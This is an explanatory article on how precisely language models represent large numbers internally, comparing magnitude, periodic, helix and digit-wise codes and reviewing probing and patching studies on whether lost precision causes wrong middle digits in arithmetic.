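# How precisely language models represent large numbers internally, and whether lost precision explains wrong middle digits

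## How a language model holds a number, and what precision means here

Large language models are neural networks that continue a text one piece at a time, and they receive numbers as text too. They have no built-in register for a value such as 48,213,975, as a calculator does, so whatever internal form they have for numbers comes from training. With that form they can do a fair amount of arithmetic without a calculator or written working, but they make more errors as numbers get longer. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models had to add two numbers of equal length and write only the answer, with 100 problems for each length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell well below 100% for every model except a version of Gemini that could run code, and most models already made a noticeable share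 of errors at 20 digits.

One proposed explanation for wrong digits in the middle of an answer is that the model represents long numbers only approximately. The easiest way to introduce the terms needed to evaluate this explanation is to follow the number 48,213,975 through a model.

### From digits to tokens

Before text reaches the network, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, the units a model reads and writes. Older tokenizers built their vocabulary from strings that were common in a large body of text, so they split numbers inconsistently. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) points out that in GPT-3, 710 might have its own token while 711 did not. Most newer models follow one of two simple rules, which the table shows along with a variant that researchers use in experiments.

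| Rule | 48213975 becomes | Models |
|---|---|---|
| One token per digit | 4 · 8 · 2 · 1 · 3 · 9 · 7 · 5 | Llama 1 and 2, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Gemma 3 |
| Groups of three from the left | 482 · 139 · 75 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Llama 3 |
| Groups of three from the right | 48 · 213 · 975 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 when the prompt has commas |

The evidence for how Claude splits numbers into tokens is indirect. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) sent Anthropic's token-counting service the first digit of a forty-digit number, then the first two, adding one digit each time. In September 2026, the token count for two Claude models rose at the first digit, the fourth, the seventh and so on, which is consistent with grouping digits in threes from the left.

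When digits are grouped from the left, a token's place value depends on how many digits follow it. In 48213975 the token 482 stands for 482 hundred-thousands, but without the final 5 it stands for 482 ten-thousands. *IGC* (2025), a paper on adding a calculator module to Llama 3.1 8B, notes that which token holds the hundreds digit depends on the length of the whole number, which is not available locally. The groups in a sum can also line up differently from those in its answer. Hugging Face's *From Digits to Decisions* gives the example 3789 + 8791 = 12580. The operands (the numbers that enter the calculation) split into 378 · 9 and 879 · 1, and the answer splits into 125 · 80. The last digits 9 and 1 each have their own token, while the 0 they produce shares one with an 8.

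The way a tokenizer splits numbers affects accuracy. Hugging Face trained models of about 1.45 billion parameters on the same data with different tokenizers, and on three-digit arithmetic the model with single-digit tokens scored 0.26, while the one that grouped digits from the left scored 0.07. Singh and Strouse raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers from 75.6% to 97.8% without retraining, by writing the numbers with commas, which forces the tokenizer to group digits from the right. They attribute the gain to better alignment between the tokens of the operands and those of the answer. Tokenization therefore causes some wrong digits, and any explanation based on lost precision has to allow for that.

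### Hidden states and attention

At each token's position, the model keeps a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers, which every layer updates. The vector at one position after a given layer is a hidden state (researchers also call it the "residual stream"). With one token per digit, 48213975 takes up eight positions and so has eight hidden states after every layer, and the model need not store the whole number in any particular one of them.

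Information in these models flows only from left to right. At the opening 4, the hidden state cannot reflect the digits that follow, or even how many there are. At the 3, it can reflect only 48213. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) found in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* that they could read the value of the digits so far, at least approximately, at every digit of an eight-digit number in the LLaMA-2 models and Mistral-7B. The final 5 is the first position where the hidden state can reflect the full value, so researchers usually examine the last token of a number.

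Attention moves information between positions. Each position assigns weights to the earlier ones and adds a weighted mix of their contents to its own state. In a prompt that ends with an equals sign, the last position has no digits of its own, so attention has to bring them in from earlier positions. *All for One* (2025) traced this in Llama-3-8B by cutting the last token's attention to earlier tokens, one layer at a time, and found that layers 15 and 16 were critical for the transfer.

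The effect of lost precision depends on what attention retrieves. The model could use one state that summarizes all of 48,213,975, in which case the precision of that summary limits the calculation. It could instead go back to the eight digit tokens, each of which only has to distinguish ten possibilities, and then an imprecise summary at the end of the number would do no harm.

### Probes and interventions

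To study how a hidden state represents a number, researchers train a probe, a small model that predicts a quantity from the hidden state. Zhu and colleagues ran 9,000 addition problems with operands of 2 to 10 digits through their models and saved the hidden states. They then fitted a linear regression from those vectors to the base-2 logarithm of the number, and tested it on problems they had held back. A flexible enough probe may find patterns that have little to do with the model, so they also trained probes to predict a random number of the same length that appeared nowhere in the prompt. Those probes did clearly worse, which suggests that the original ones were detecting information about the number in the hidden states.

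A probe that recovers a quantity perfectly doesn't show that the model uses it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, observes that early work largely assumed it did. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a tiny network that takes three numbers, i, j and k, and has three internal units, which hold i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output copies the second unit and ignores the other two. A probe on the first unit recovers i + j without error, but deleting that unit would not change the output. A failed probe doesn't show that the information is missing, either, because the probe may be looking for the wrong shape. For example, a linear probe will do badly on a quantity that the model has arranged in a circle.

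To find out what the model uses, researchers change a hidden state in the middle of a run and see how the output changes. Steering adds or blends in a chosen vector, such as the direction along which a probe reads size. Patching copies in a state from another run. Zhu and colleagues gave Mistral-7B the sum 5678 + 1234, which it answered correctly with 6912. They ran it again with 9999 in place of 5678, then copied single states at layer 8 from the second run into the first. When they replaced the state at the 8 with the state from the last 9, the answer became 6913, as if the sum had been 5679 + 1234. A probe can read the value 9999 from the copied state, but the answer rose by only one, so the model used only the digit 9 from that state.

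This is one example with four-digit numbers in a model from 2023, so it can't show whether the same holds for longer numbers. Later layers also sometimes compensate for an intervention, so finding no effect from changing a state is poor evidence that the state doesn't matter.

### Two meanings of resolution

Here, "resolution" and "precision" both mean the smallest difference between two numbers that one can detect from the hidden state. There are two ways to measure it, and they can give very different results.

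One meaning of precision is relative error in the value. Zhu and colleagues, for instance, count a probe's estimate as approximately accurate if it lies within 1% of the true number. For 48,213,975, 1% is about 482,000, so such an estimate can be anywhere from roughly 47.73 million to 48.70 million. Its first digit has to be 4. The second is 8 over nearly three quarters of the range and 7 over the rest. The third can be any digit from 0 to 9, and the 1% limit doesn't constrain the remaining five. Determining each further digit requires cutting the error roughly tenfold. Rounding gives the exact number only if the estimate is within half a unit, which is one part in 96 million.

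The other measure checks whether each digit is correct. By this standard, 48,913,975 is a good reading of 48,213,975 because seven of its eight digits are correct, although its value is off by 1.5%. The numbers 47,999,999 and 48,000,000 share only their first digit, although they differ by one. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) uses this contrast between value and digits to suggest why a model might store numbers as digits. Noise of 1% can turn 120 into 121 if the model stores it as a point on a line, but if the model stores 1, 2 and 0 separately, a 1% disturbance to each leaves all three readable.

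The suitable measure of precision depends on how a model encodes numbers. Researchers have described magnitude codes (a direction or curve that tracks size), periodic codes (sine and cosine features that repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100), a generalized helix that joins a periodic code to a magnitude direction, and digit-wise codes with a component for each digit. Models may well mix them. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* asked models how similar pairs of integers were, and found that a blend of distance on a logarithmic scale and the number of character edits needed to turn one integer into the other fitted their answers.

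How precisely a hidden state represents a number is a separate question from the hardware number format, meaning the bits a computer uses to store each entry of the state. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps between two and three significant decimal digits per entry, but a model isn't limited to numbers of that length, because a hidden state has thousands of entries and can spread a number over many of them. More bits per entry also wouldn't make a representation more precise if training had left it coarse. The format may still affect arithmetic, and Bie and colleagues' list of proposed improvements includes a 2024 study by Feng and colleagues on increasing numerical precision.

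### Carries and middle digits

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) illustrate carrying with 123 + 392 + 136 = 651. On paper, you start at the right. The units add up to 11, so you write 1 and carry 1. The tens add up to 14, or 15 with the carry, so you write 5 and carry 1. The hundreds add up to 5, or 6 with the carry.

A language model that answers directly writes the 6 first, so it needs the carry from two columns whose digits it has not yet written. Wen and colleagues define a column's carry potential as the total value flowing into it from everything to its right, before rounding down to a whole carry. For the hundreds column, this is 1.4 from the tens plus 0.11 from the units, or 1.51, which rounds down to a carry of 1. An internal estimate of 1.3 or 1.8 would give the same carry. Changing 136 to 184 raises the potential to 1.99 and the sum to 699, while changing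 it to 185 raises them to 2.00 and 700. A model that can't distinguish 1.99 from 2.00 therefore has to guess the first digit.

The middle digit of 651 is the 5, and in longer results the middle digits are those not among the first or last. In principle, they are the hardest to get right. No carry enters the last digit, and a rough estimate of the total usually settles the first. A middle digit depends on the exact sum of its column and on a carry from the right, and a rough estimate helps with neither. Multiplication is harder because the carries are larger and vary more. *Close enough?* (2026) gives 17 as the highest carry potential in a product of two two-digit numbers, compared with a maximum of 3 when adding three numbers.

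### The hypothesis in three links

Zhu and colleagues put forward a version of the precision hypothesis in 2024. Lost number values, they wrote, would "inevitably bring errors to subsequent computation, especially for large input numbers". Applied to middle digits, the claim is a chain:

1. Hidden states resolve large numbers less finely than small ones.
2. The model computes from those blurred states.
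3. The blur produces the wrong middle digits.

Probes can test the first link, but testing the second requires interventions, because a model may not use everything a probe can read. In Mistral-7B, for example, a probe could read the value 9999, but the addition used only a single digit. Testing the third link also requires evidence that the internal quantity is off in the same problems, and in the same direction, as the written digit.

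A model with a perfect copy of both operands can still get digits wrong, because it could line up the wrong columns or drop a carry. *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, a survey (Ni, 2026), separates such faulty execution of procedures from faulty representation of numbers. Wen and colleagues' own explanation falls somewhere between the two. They suppose that noise disturbs the model's estimate of the carry potential, and they attribute the noise partly to the "limited precision of superposition", meaning the storage of several quantities in one hidden state along overlapping directions. That loss of precision would produce wrong digits, but it would affect a quantity the model works out along the way, and the operands themselves could still be represented exactly.

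## What each kind of number code can resolve in principle

The first link of the hypothesis is that hidden states resolve large numbers less finely than small ones. Whether this is true depends on the number code. Each code's geometry determines which digits noise destroys first, so we can work out the expected pattern of errors before looking inside any model.

This comparison assumes that noise can shift a reading by up to a twentieth of its full range, which is a twentieth of the length of a line or 18 degrees on a circle. Noise is anything that disturbs the hidden state, such as interference from other information stored in it. This noise level is arbitrary, but 18 degrees is convenient because it is half the gap between neighbours when ten digits are spaced evenly around a circle. The example number is 637, in a code that covers 0 to 1,000.

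### Magnitude codes

A linear code stores a number x as αx along one direction, where α is a fixed scale. If noise adds ε, the reading becomes x + ε/α, so the error doesn't depend on x. If the error can reach 50 on a line from 0 to 1,000, then 637 can read as anything from 587 to 687. The first digit is probably 6 but could be 5, and the tens digit could be anything. The error for 12 can also reach 50, which is more than four times the number itself.

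A longer line would reduce the error, but its length is limited because language models rescale their hidden states to a standard size before using them. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025) describes how this affects xVal, a hand-designed code that multiplies one learned vector by the number's value. Because of the rescaling, all of xVal's inputs have to fit between −5 and 5. If numbers up to a million are mapped onto the positive half of that range, neighbouring integers are 0.000005 apart.

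A logarithmic code stores β·ln(x) instead, where β is the scale. Noise of ε multiplies the reading by e^(ε/β), so the relative error is constant and the absolute error grows with the number. The codes for x and x + 1 are about β/x apart, so neighbouring integers crowd together as x grows. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) reports crowding of this kind in hidden states.

On the logarithmic code, the range from 1 to 1,000 spans three powers of ten, so an error of a twentieth of the range is a factor of about 1.41. The code can then read 637 as anything from 451 to 900, much worse than the linear code, and 12 as anything from 8.5 to 17, much better. The two codes are about equally precise somewhere between 120 and 170. Both lose digits from the right, but the logarithmic code keeps roughly the same number of leading digits however long the number is.

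It can be hard to tell whether a model's number code is linear or logarithmic. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) points out that a linear probe can do well on a logarithmic code, because a logarithmic curve is close to straight over short ranges. A successful linear probe therefore doesn't establish that the error stays constant as numbers grow.

### Periodic codes

A periodic code stores the pair cos(2πx/T) and sin(2πx/T), which places x on a circle where one full turn covers T numbers. A full turn is 2π radians, so phase noise of s radians causes an error of T·s/2π. At 18 degrees this comes to T/20:

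- ±0.5 on a circle with period 10
- ±5 on a circle with period 100
- ±50 on a circle with period 1,000

On the period-10 circle, 637 sits at 252 degrees, together with 7, 17, 627 and every other number ending in 7. Noise below 18 degrees moves it less than halfway to the position for 6 or 8, so the last digit can still be read correctly. The circle doesn't encode the other digits. The period-1,000 circle distinguishes all numbers from 0 to 999 in principle, but its error of 50 is as large as the linear code's.

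The last digit can tolerate even more noise if the code also has periods 2 and 5. The remainders after dividing by 2 and by 5 together identify the digit. For example, 7 is the only odd digit that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. The five positions on a period-5 circle are 72 degrees apart, and the two on a period-2 circle are 180 degrees apart, so reading the digit this way tolerates phase noise of up to 36 degrees, half the smaller spacing.

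These figures assume circles of equal radius. The same disturbance to the hidden state causes a smaller phase error on a larger circle, so a model could make its long-period circles more precise by enlarging them. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that the periodic components they fitted to the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J are larger for longer periods. But a period-100 circle would need ten times the radius of a period-10 circle to resolve numbers as finely.

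A strong periodic component doesn't guarantee low phase noise. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) studied the vectors that models assign to the tokens 0 to 999 before any layer has processed them. The strength of the component at period T reflects how far apart the average vectors are for numbers with different remainders after division by T. To tell the remainders apart, a probe also needs the vectors for each remainder to be close together. The paper constructs an example in which the strength and this scatter vary independently. Even a count of how often each number occurs in text has peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10.

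Several imprecise circles can together give an exact number. Suppose the number is 637 and each circle is accurate to within 18 degrees. The period-10 circle gives a last digit of 7. The period-100 circle puts the last two digits between 32 and 42, and only 37 ends in 7. The period-1,000 circle puts the number between 587 and 687, and only 637 ends in 37. This accuracy is enough because each circle only has to distinguish ten candidates.

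This works only if the model determines the short periods first and uses them to correct the long ones. If it read the hundreds digit directly from the period-1,000 circle, numbers near a boundary could come out wrong. The digit changes from 4 to 5 at 180 degrees, and 499 is at 179.64 degrees while 501 is at 180.36. With half a degree of noise, 499 could come out as 599 and 501 as 401, even if the other digits are right. Kreitner and colleagues describe the problem as a mixing of digits. The position of 637 on the circle is 0.637 of a turn, made up of 0.6 from the hundreds, 0.03 from the tens and 0.007 from the units, and a model has to remove the smaller contributions to recover the hundreds digit cleanly.

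Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, described an early example of long-period waves locating an answer roughly and short-period waves separating it from its neighbours. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on sums up to 520, each a single token, and broke down its scores for possible answers into waves. For 15 + 93, a wave with period 520 raised the scores of numbers around 108 but could hardly separate them. A wave of that period that peaks at 108 is only 0.007% lower at 107, whereas a wave with period 2 goes from its highest point to its lowest over the same step. The sum of the five strongest waves was enough to single out 108.

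### The generalized helix and the gap in the middle

For a number a, the generalized helix of Kantamneni and Tegmark has the terms

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …] with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The formula therefore has nine terms, and a fitted matrix converts them into a full hidden state. The periods 2, 5 and 10 stood out in GPT-J's hidden states. The researchers added a period of 100 because its component was also large and because people write numbers in base 10. They fitted the formula to the numbers 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each of these numbers is a single token in all three models.

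At the assumed noise level, a helix whose line runs from 0 to 1,000 can represent 637 exactly. The line narrows the value to between 587 and 687, and the circles give 37 as the last two digits.

If the line is stretched to 100 million and the stored number is 48,213,975, the line can be off by up to 5 million, so it places the value between about 43.2 and 53.2 million. The circles still give 75 as the last two digits. Every hundredth number in that range ends in 75, which leaves about 100,000 candidates. The first digit is 4 or 5, the last two are certain, and the five in between are open. If the longest period were 10, there would be a million candidates and six open digits.

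More generally, a magnitude error of ±E and a longest reliable period of T leave about 2E/T candidates, so the number of candidates shrinks only in proportion to the error. With T = 100, even an estimate within 1% of 48,213,975 would leave about 9,600 numbers ending in 75.

A model that relies on a rough magnitude and a period-10 feature should usually get the first and last digits right, but the middle digits only by chance. Its errors should be multiples of 10, or of 100 if it also has a reliable period-100 feature.

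The gap appears because the code has no component at the intermediate scales, and adding longer periods would close it. The hand-designed encoder in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) has a circle for every power of ten from 0.001 to a trillion, plus a logarithmic magnitude term. At 18 degrees of noise, its circles from 10 to 100 million would be enough to recover 48,213,975. Fits to numbers below 100 can't show whether ordinary training produces such long periods.

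The prediction applies to a single hidden state, so the wide gap appears only if the model calculates from one state that summarizes the whole number. A three-digit token has at most one middle digit to resolve.

### Digit-wise codes

A digit-wise code closes the gap in another way, by giving each digit its own circle. For a digit t, Levy and Geva use the pair

circle(t) = [cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10)].

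Each digit is read back by converting the angle of the point on its circle to a value between 0 and 10. The number 637 becomes three angles: 216 degrees for the 6, 108 for the 3 and 252 for the 7. Neighbouring digits are 36 degrees apart on every circle, so noise of up to 18 degrees is harmless in both the hundreds and the units. If one digit is misread, it changes by one (9 and 0 are neighbours) and the others stay the same.

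Giving each digit its own circle also moves 499 and 501 farther apart. Their hundreds digits are 36 degrees apart, as are their tens digits, because 9 and 0 are adjacent on the circle. Their units digits are 72 degrees apart. On the period-1,000 circle, the two numbers are less than one degree apart.

Digit-wise codes have a disadvantage when adding numbers, because the model has to work out the carries separately. Kreitner and colleagues show that with an ordinary periodic code, a model can add two numbers by adding their angles. For 637 + 185, the angles on the period-1,000 circle are 0.637 and 0.185 of a full turn. They add up to 0.822, which is correct without any separate carrying, although the noise in the two angles adds up too. With a separate circle for each digit, 6 + 1 gives 7, 3 + 8 gives 1, and 7 + 5 gives 2, so the result is 712 instead of 822 because both carries are missing.

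Even the periodic code doesn't let a network multiply numbers directly. Kreitner and colleagues argue that the network has to recover the digits from the circles first, then multiply them, add up the columns, carry, and convert the result back into angles.

### Resistance to noise and its price

Levy and Geva argue that storing digits separately resists noise, using the example of a single disturbance that turns 120 into 121. The advantage grows over a series of steps. If a number is stored as a position on a line, ten steps that each add an independent error of 1% leave a typical error of about 3%. With separate digits, the model can move each digit back to the nearest of its ten positions after every step, so small errors don't build up. However, Levy and Geva did not measure how much noise a model has.

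This protection fails fairly abruptly as phase noise grows. If the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4.5 degrees, fewer than one digit in 10,000 is wrong. At 9 degrees, nearly one in 20 is wrong. At that rate, an eight-digit number would have at least one wrong digit about 31% of the time if the errors are independent, even though each digit is represented as precisely as in a short number. A decline in accuracy with length therefore doesn't by itself show that long numbers have less precise digits.

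The other limit is the number of directions available in the hidden state, because each additional digit needs its own circle. The proof in Kreitner and colleagues uses a general counting argument. If each component can take P distinguishable states, representing N different numbers requires at least log(N)/log(P) components. A circle with a tolerance of 18 degrees has ten distinguishable states, so eight digits need eight circles, or sixteen directions, and long periodic codes need the same number.

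Sixteen directions are few in a state with thousands of entries, but the state also has to hold the model's other information, which disturbs the digits if the directions overlap. As a rough guide, two random directions in a state with 4,096 entries typically overlap by about 1/64. At that overlap, about 400 other features of equal strength would all have to be active at once for their combined interference to reach 18 degrees. Training can arrange directions better than chance, or give some digits less strength than others, so this calculation doesn't give a real model's limit. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) did find a limit in practice in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*. Their probes could read earlier parts of a number from its last token, but much less reliably once the number was longer than three tokens.

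### Hardware precision

*How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves several theorems about when the number of bits used to store each entry of the hidden state makes arithmetic possible or impossible. The theorems cover transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with a fixed number of layers. They assume that the model writes the answer directly and that each token holds at most a fixed number of digits.

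In their low-precision setting, which represents formats such as 4-bit or 8-bit integers, each entry has a fixed number of bits regardless of input length. In the standard-precision setting, the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input length. The researchers treat the 32-bit format as an example because 32 bits is a reasonable match for inputs of about 100,000 tokens. The table shows how large the hidden state has to be.

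| Task | Low precision | Standard precision |
|---|---|---|
| Add two numbers of n digits | Growth with n² is enough | A constant size is enough |
| Add k numbers of n digits | No polynomial in n and k is enough | A constant size is enough |
| Multiply two numbers of n digits | No polynomial in the number of digits is enough | Growth with n² is enough |

The impossibility results follow from a limit on counting. A low-precision transformer with a fixed number of layers and polynomial size can compute only what shallow circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that such circuits can't decide whether most of their inputs are ones. Adding a long list of zeros and ones would answer that question, so these models can't add arbitrarily long lists. Feng and colleagues show that multiplication is at least as hard. With standard precision, a single entry has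 enough bits to hold the count.

These theorems bound what any choice of weights could compute as problems grow without limit. They don't show what code a trained model has learned, at what length it fails, or which digits it gets wrong. They also don't explain errors in adding two numbers, since low precision is enough for that if the hidden state is large enough. Feng and colleagues prove this by building a transformer that copies each digit of both operands into its own slot and works out the carries from those digits. This digit-wise code represents long numbers exactly with only a few bits per entry.

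They also tested a trained model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. When they reduced it from 16-bit to 4-bit precision, its accuracy at adding three numbers fell by nearly 20% as the numbers got longer. Rounding can damage any part of the calculation, so the drop doesn't show that the model had lost the operands.

### The errors each code should produce

The final table gives the errors to expect when a model reads back a single stored number. Mistakes in carrying would add to these errors.

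| Code | Digits that fail first | Expected pattern of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Linear magnitude | The last digits, up to the same place for all numbers | Readings scatter around the true value, equally widely for small and large numbers |
| Logarithmic magnitude | The last digits, and more of them as numbers grow | Readings scatter in proportion to the size of the number |
| Short periods only (2, 5, 10) | Every digit before the last | Errors are multiples of 10 and can be very large |
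| Periods at every power of ten | Digits close to a boundary, if the model reads each circle alone | One digit is off by one, mostly near round numbers, as when 499 becomes 599 |
| Generalized helix (a line plus periods up to 100) | The middle digits | Errors are multiples of 100 but small compared with the number |
| Digit-wise | No particular place, as long as there is room for every digit | One digit is off by one, in any place, and the others are correct |

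## How well a number's size can be read from hidden states

If hidden states represent large numbers less precisely than small ones, a probe that estimates a number's size from them should become less accurate as numbers get longer. Zhu and colleagues published an early test of this in January 2024, using three 2023 models: LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B. Their probes easily estimated a number's rough size but were often off by more than 1%. Researchers have since disagreed about what kind of scale such probes are reading.

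### A close fit with large errors

The 9,000 addition problems covered operand lengths from 2 to 10 digits equally, and both operands in a problem had the same length. The probes used ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. They predicted each operand's base-2 logarithm from the hidden state at its last digit. At every layer, the predictions correlated very closely with the true logarithms, but fewer than half corresponded to a number within 1% of the true one.

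Both results can be true because the numbers cover such a wide range. R², the usual measure of fit, is the share of variation in the target that the predictions account for. Between 10 and 10 billion, nearly all the variation in the logarithm comes from the number of digits. The table shows what an ideal estimator would score on this mix of lengths if it knew only part of each number and guessed the rest as well as possible.

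| Known about the number | R² for the logarithm | Estimates within 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Its length | 0.990 | about 1% |
| Its length and first digit | 0.9998 | about 11% |
| Its length and first two digits | 0.999998 | over 80% |

A probe can therefore reach an R² of 0.99 without any information about the digits themselves. Fewer than half of the predictions from Zhu and colleagues' probes were within 1% of the true value, so the probes typically extracted less information than a number's length and first two digits provide.

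In the first layer of LLaMA-2-7B, the probe gave similar predictions for all numbers of the same length. By layer 10 the predictions were close to the true values, but by layer 30 they had become noisy. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model first estimates a number's size from how many tokens it has, then refines the estimate, and may lose some information in the process.

In eight-digit numbers, the value of the digits so far was predicted from the hidden state at each position. The share of predictions within 1% fell markedly from the first digits to the last, though less in Mistral-7B than in the LLaMA-2 models, while R² stayed about the same. The numbers compared at each position all have the same length, so differences in length no longer inflate R². Even so, an estimate from the first two digits has an R² of 0.9998 and one from the first digit alone has 0.98, so accuracy within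 1% could drop from over 80% to 11% while R² fell by only 0.02.

This decline is the most direct evidence that readings of size get coarser as numbers grow, but the probe itself may account for part of it. There are only 90 possible two-digit beginnings, so the probe can train on each one many times and learn where it belongs, but it trains on almost none of the 90 million eight-digit numbers. The models' own sums also became much less accurate at six digits, and Zhu and colleagues suggest the two declines may be connected. But many things get harder as numbers get longer, so the declines could have separate causes.

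Zhu and colleagues left open whether the models store numbers imprecisely or in a non-linear form that their probes missed. They also tried a small neural network with 256 internal units as a probe, and it did no better than linear regression. But a general-purpose network trained on about 7,000 examples could easily miss a periodic code. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) tried four kinds of probe on the vectors that models assign to the single-token numbers 0 to 999, before any layer processes them. A probe built from sine waves consistently beat the regression that Zhu and colleagues had used, and it usually recovered the exact integer, even for numbers it had not seen in training. A linear probe's error therefore greatly overstates how much information is missing for numbers that have their own token. It is still unknown whether the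 same is true for a number spread over eight tokens.

### Linear or logarithmic

In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu and colleagues trained their probes to predict a number's logarithm, although the title suggests a linear scale. They chose the logarithm for numerical stability, because the raw values ranged so widely. Regression then finds the combination of features that best approximates the logarithm. A number's length and first digit are enough for a very good approximation, so a probe could succeed on a hidden state that held separate digits and had no direction for size.

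In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), probes could decode an arithmetic quantity in 1,445 of 1,620 cases (89%). Most of the directions they used overlapped more than expected by chance, partly because the quantities depended on the same digits. The paper concludes that probe accuracy alone is not evidence of structure specific to one quantity.

Principal component analysis (PCA) doesn't require choosing a target, because it finds the direction along which hidden states vary most without using the numbers' values. *Number Representations in LLMs* applied it in 2025 to clusters of numbers around powers of ten: 1 to 20, 81 to 120, 981 to 1,020 and so on. The researchers prompted the model to copy a number after an equals sign, took the hidden state at that sign, and kept only the numbers that the model copied correctly.

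They then compared the gaps between the clusters' average positions, using the ratio β of each gap to the one before it. On a linear scale, each gap is ten times the previous one, so β is 10. On a logarithmic scale, the gaps are equal and β is 1. A β below 1 means the scale is more compressed than a logarithmic one. The table compares PCA with partial least squares (PLS), a method for finding a direction that tracks a given target, in this case the raw value. The last two columns show how well positions along the PCA direction follow the correct order, with 1 for a perfect match. The letter strings were a control and had the same lengths in tokens as the numbers.

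| Model | β with PCA | β with PLS | Order, numbers | Order, letter strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.54 | 4.65 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 1.15 | 0.95 | 0.11 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.83 | 2.62 | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.05 | 14.87 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.14 | 2.00 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct | 1.33 | 1.93 | 0.93 | 0.57 |

Under PCA, all six models have a scale much closer to logarithmic than to linear, though the numbers in LLaMA-3.1-8B are so far out of order that its β means little. Fitting to a target biases the result towards that target's scale, whether linear or logarithmic. Mistral-7B's scale is nearly logarithmic under PCA, for example, but its β rises to 14.87 (standard deviation 8.28) when the target is the raw values.

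The clusters also limit what these results can show about precision. The design includes no numbers between 1,020 and 9,981, so it measures how far apart the model places the powers of ten, not whether the model can distinguish 4,821 from 4,822.

### Distances, discrimination and steering

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, by the independent researcher Jon-Paul Cacioli, compared the two scales in March 2026 using methods from the study of human perception. Under Weber's law, the smallest difference people can notice is a fixed proportion of the quantity, so someone who can just tell 10 from 12 needs about 120 to notice a difference from 100. A logarithmic code with constant noise would behave the same way.

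Cacioli placed each of 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in five sentences, such as "The number [N] is a quantity", and averaged the hidden states for each number. He then measured the distances between all 325 pairs of averages. This method, called representational similarity analysis, needs no probe. The distance between two numbers' averages should depend on the numbers' difference if the scale is linear and on their ratio if it is logarithmic.

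A logarithmic scale, which spaces numbers by their ratios, fitted the measured distances better than a linear scale at all 16 of the later layers in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. In Llama, the rank correlation between measured and predicted distances was 0.93 to 0.96 for the logarithmic scale and 0.51 to 0.69 for the linear one. The logarithmic scale also fitted better in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Cacioli added later, but the fit was weaker. Cacioli notes that the method can't show that the scale is exactly logarithmic, because any smooth curve that flattens as numbers grow would give similar results.

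He also tested whether the models could compare quantities. A Weber fraction is the smallest relative difference between two quantities that a person or model can detect. For pairs such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", Llama's Weber fraction was 0.20, within the range he gives for people (0.10 to 0.25), but the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.04 to 0.36. Qwen's was 0.18, with an interval reaching 1.53. Mistral's was 0.53, and the absolute difference between the quantities predicted its answers better than their ratio did.

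When the pairs were written in digits, Llama and Qwen picked the larger number 99.9% of the time, so the 20% threshold shouldn't be taken as the precision of numbers in digits. Mistral scored only 50% because it favoured one answer position, which Cacioli attributes to its instruction training. But Llama and Mistral both scored above 97% on digit comparisons in another part of the study, so the prompt format may have contributed to Mistral's low score.

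The study's "precision gradient" measures resolution less well than its name suggests. It is the inverse of the distance between the hidden states of neighbouring test values, so it falls as those states move apart, even though the values become easier to distinguish. The test values are also unevenly spaced, from 1 apart at the bottom of the range to 300 apart at the top. The measure declined as numbers grew at 31 of 33 layers in Llama but at none in Qwen, and Mistral didn't show the pattern for numbers. Cacioli counts his hypothesis of a general decline as unsupported.

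For the causal test, he had the models compare two quantities while he steered them along the direction a probe used to read logarithmic size. Steering did not work best where the logarithmic pattern was strongest. At layer 5 of Llama, where the pattern was modest, steering shifted the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points, about four times as much as steering in random directions. At layer 23, where the pattern was strongest, it had only 1.2 times the effect of random steering. The ratios differed less in Mistral, at 2.9 in an early layer and 2.3 in a late one.

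These results came from an exploratory analysis. The test Cacioli planned in advance used numbers written in digits, and steering failed his criterion in both models. The models answered nearly every comparison correctly, which left little room for an effect. The probe had 4,096 weights to fit 26 numbers and could do so perfectly in many ways, so the direction it found may not be the one the model uses. Late layers might also use size in a form that steering along one direction doesn't affect. A clear logarithmic pattern therefore doesn't establish that the model uses it to compare numbers. The same caution applies to addition, because replacing a state in Zhu and colleagues' patching experiments changed the sum by a single digit's worth.

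### Spacing, scatter and training data

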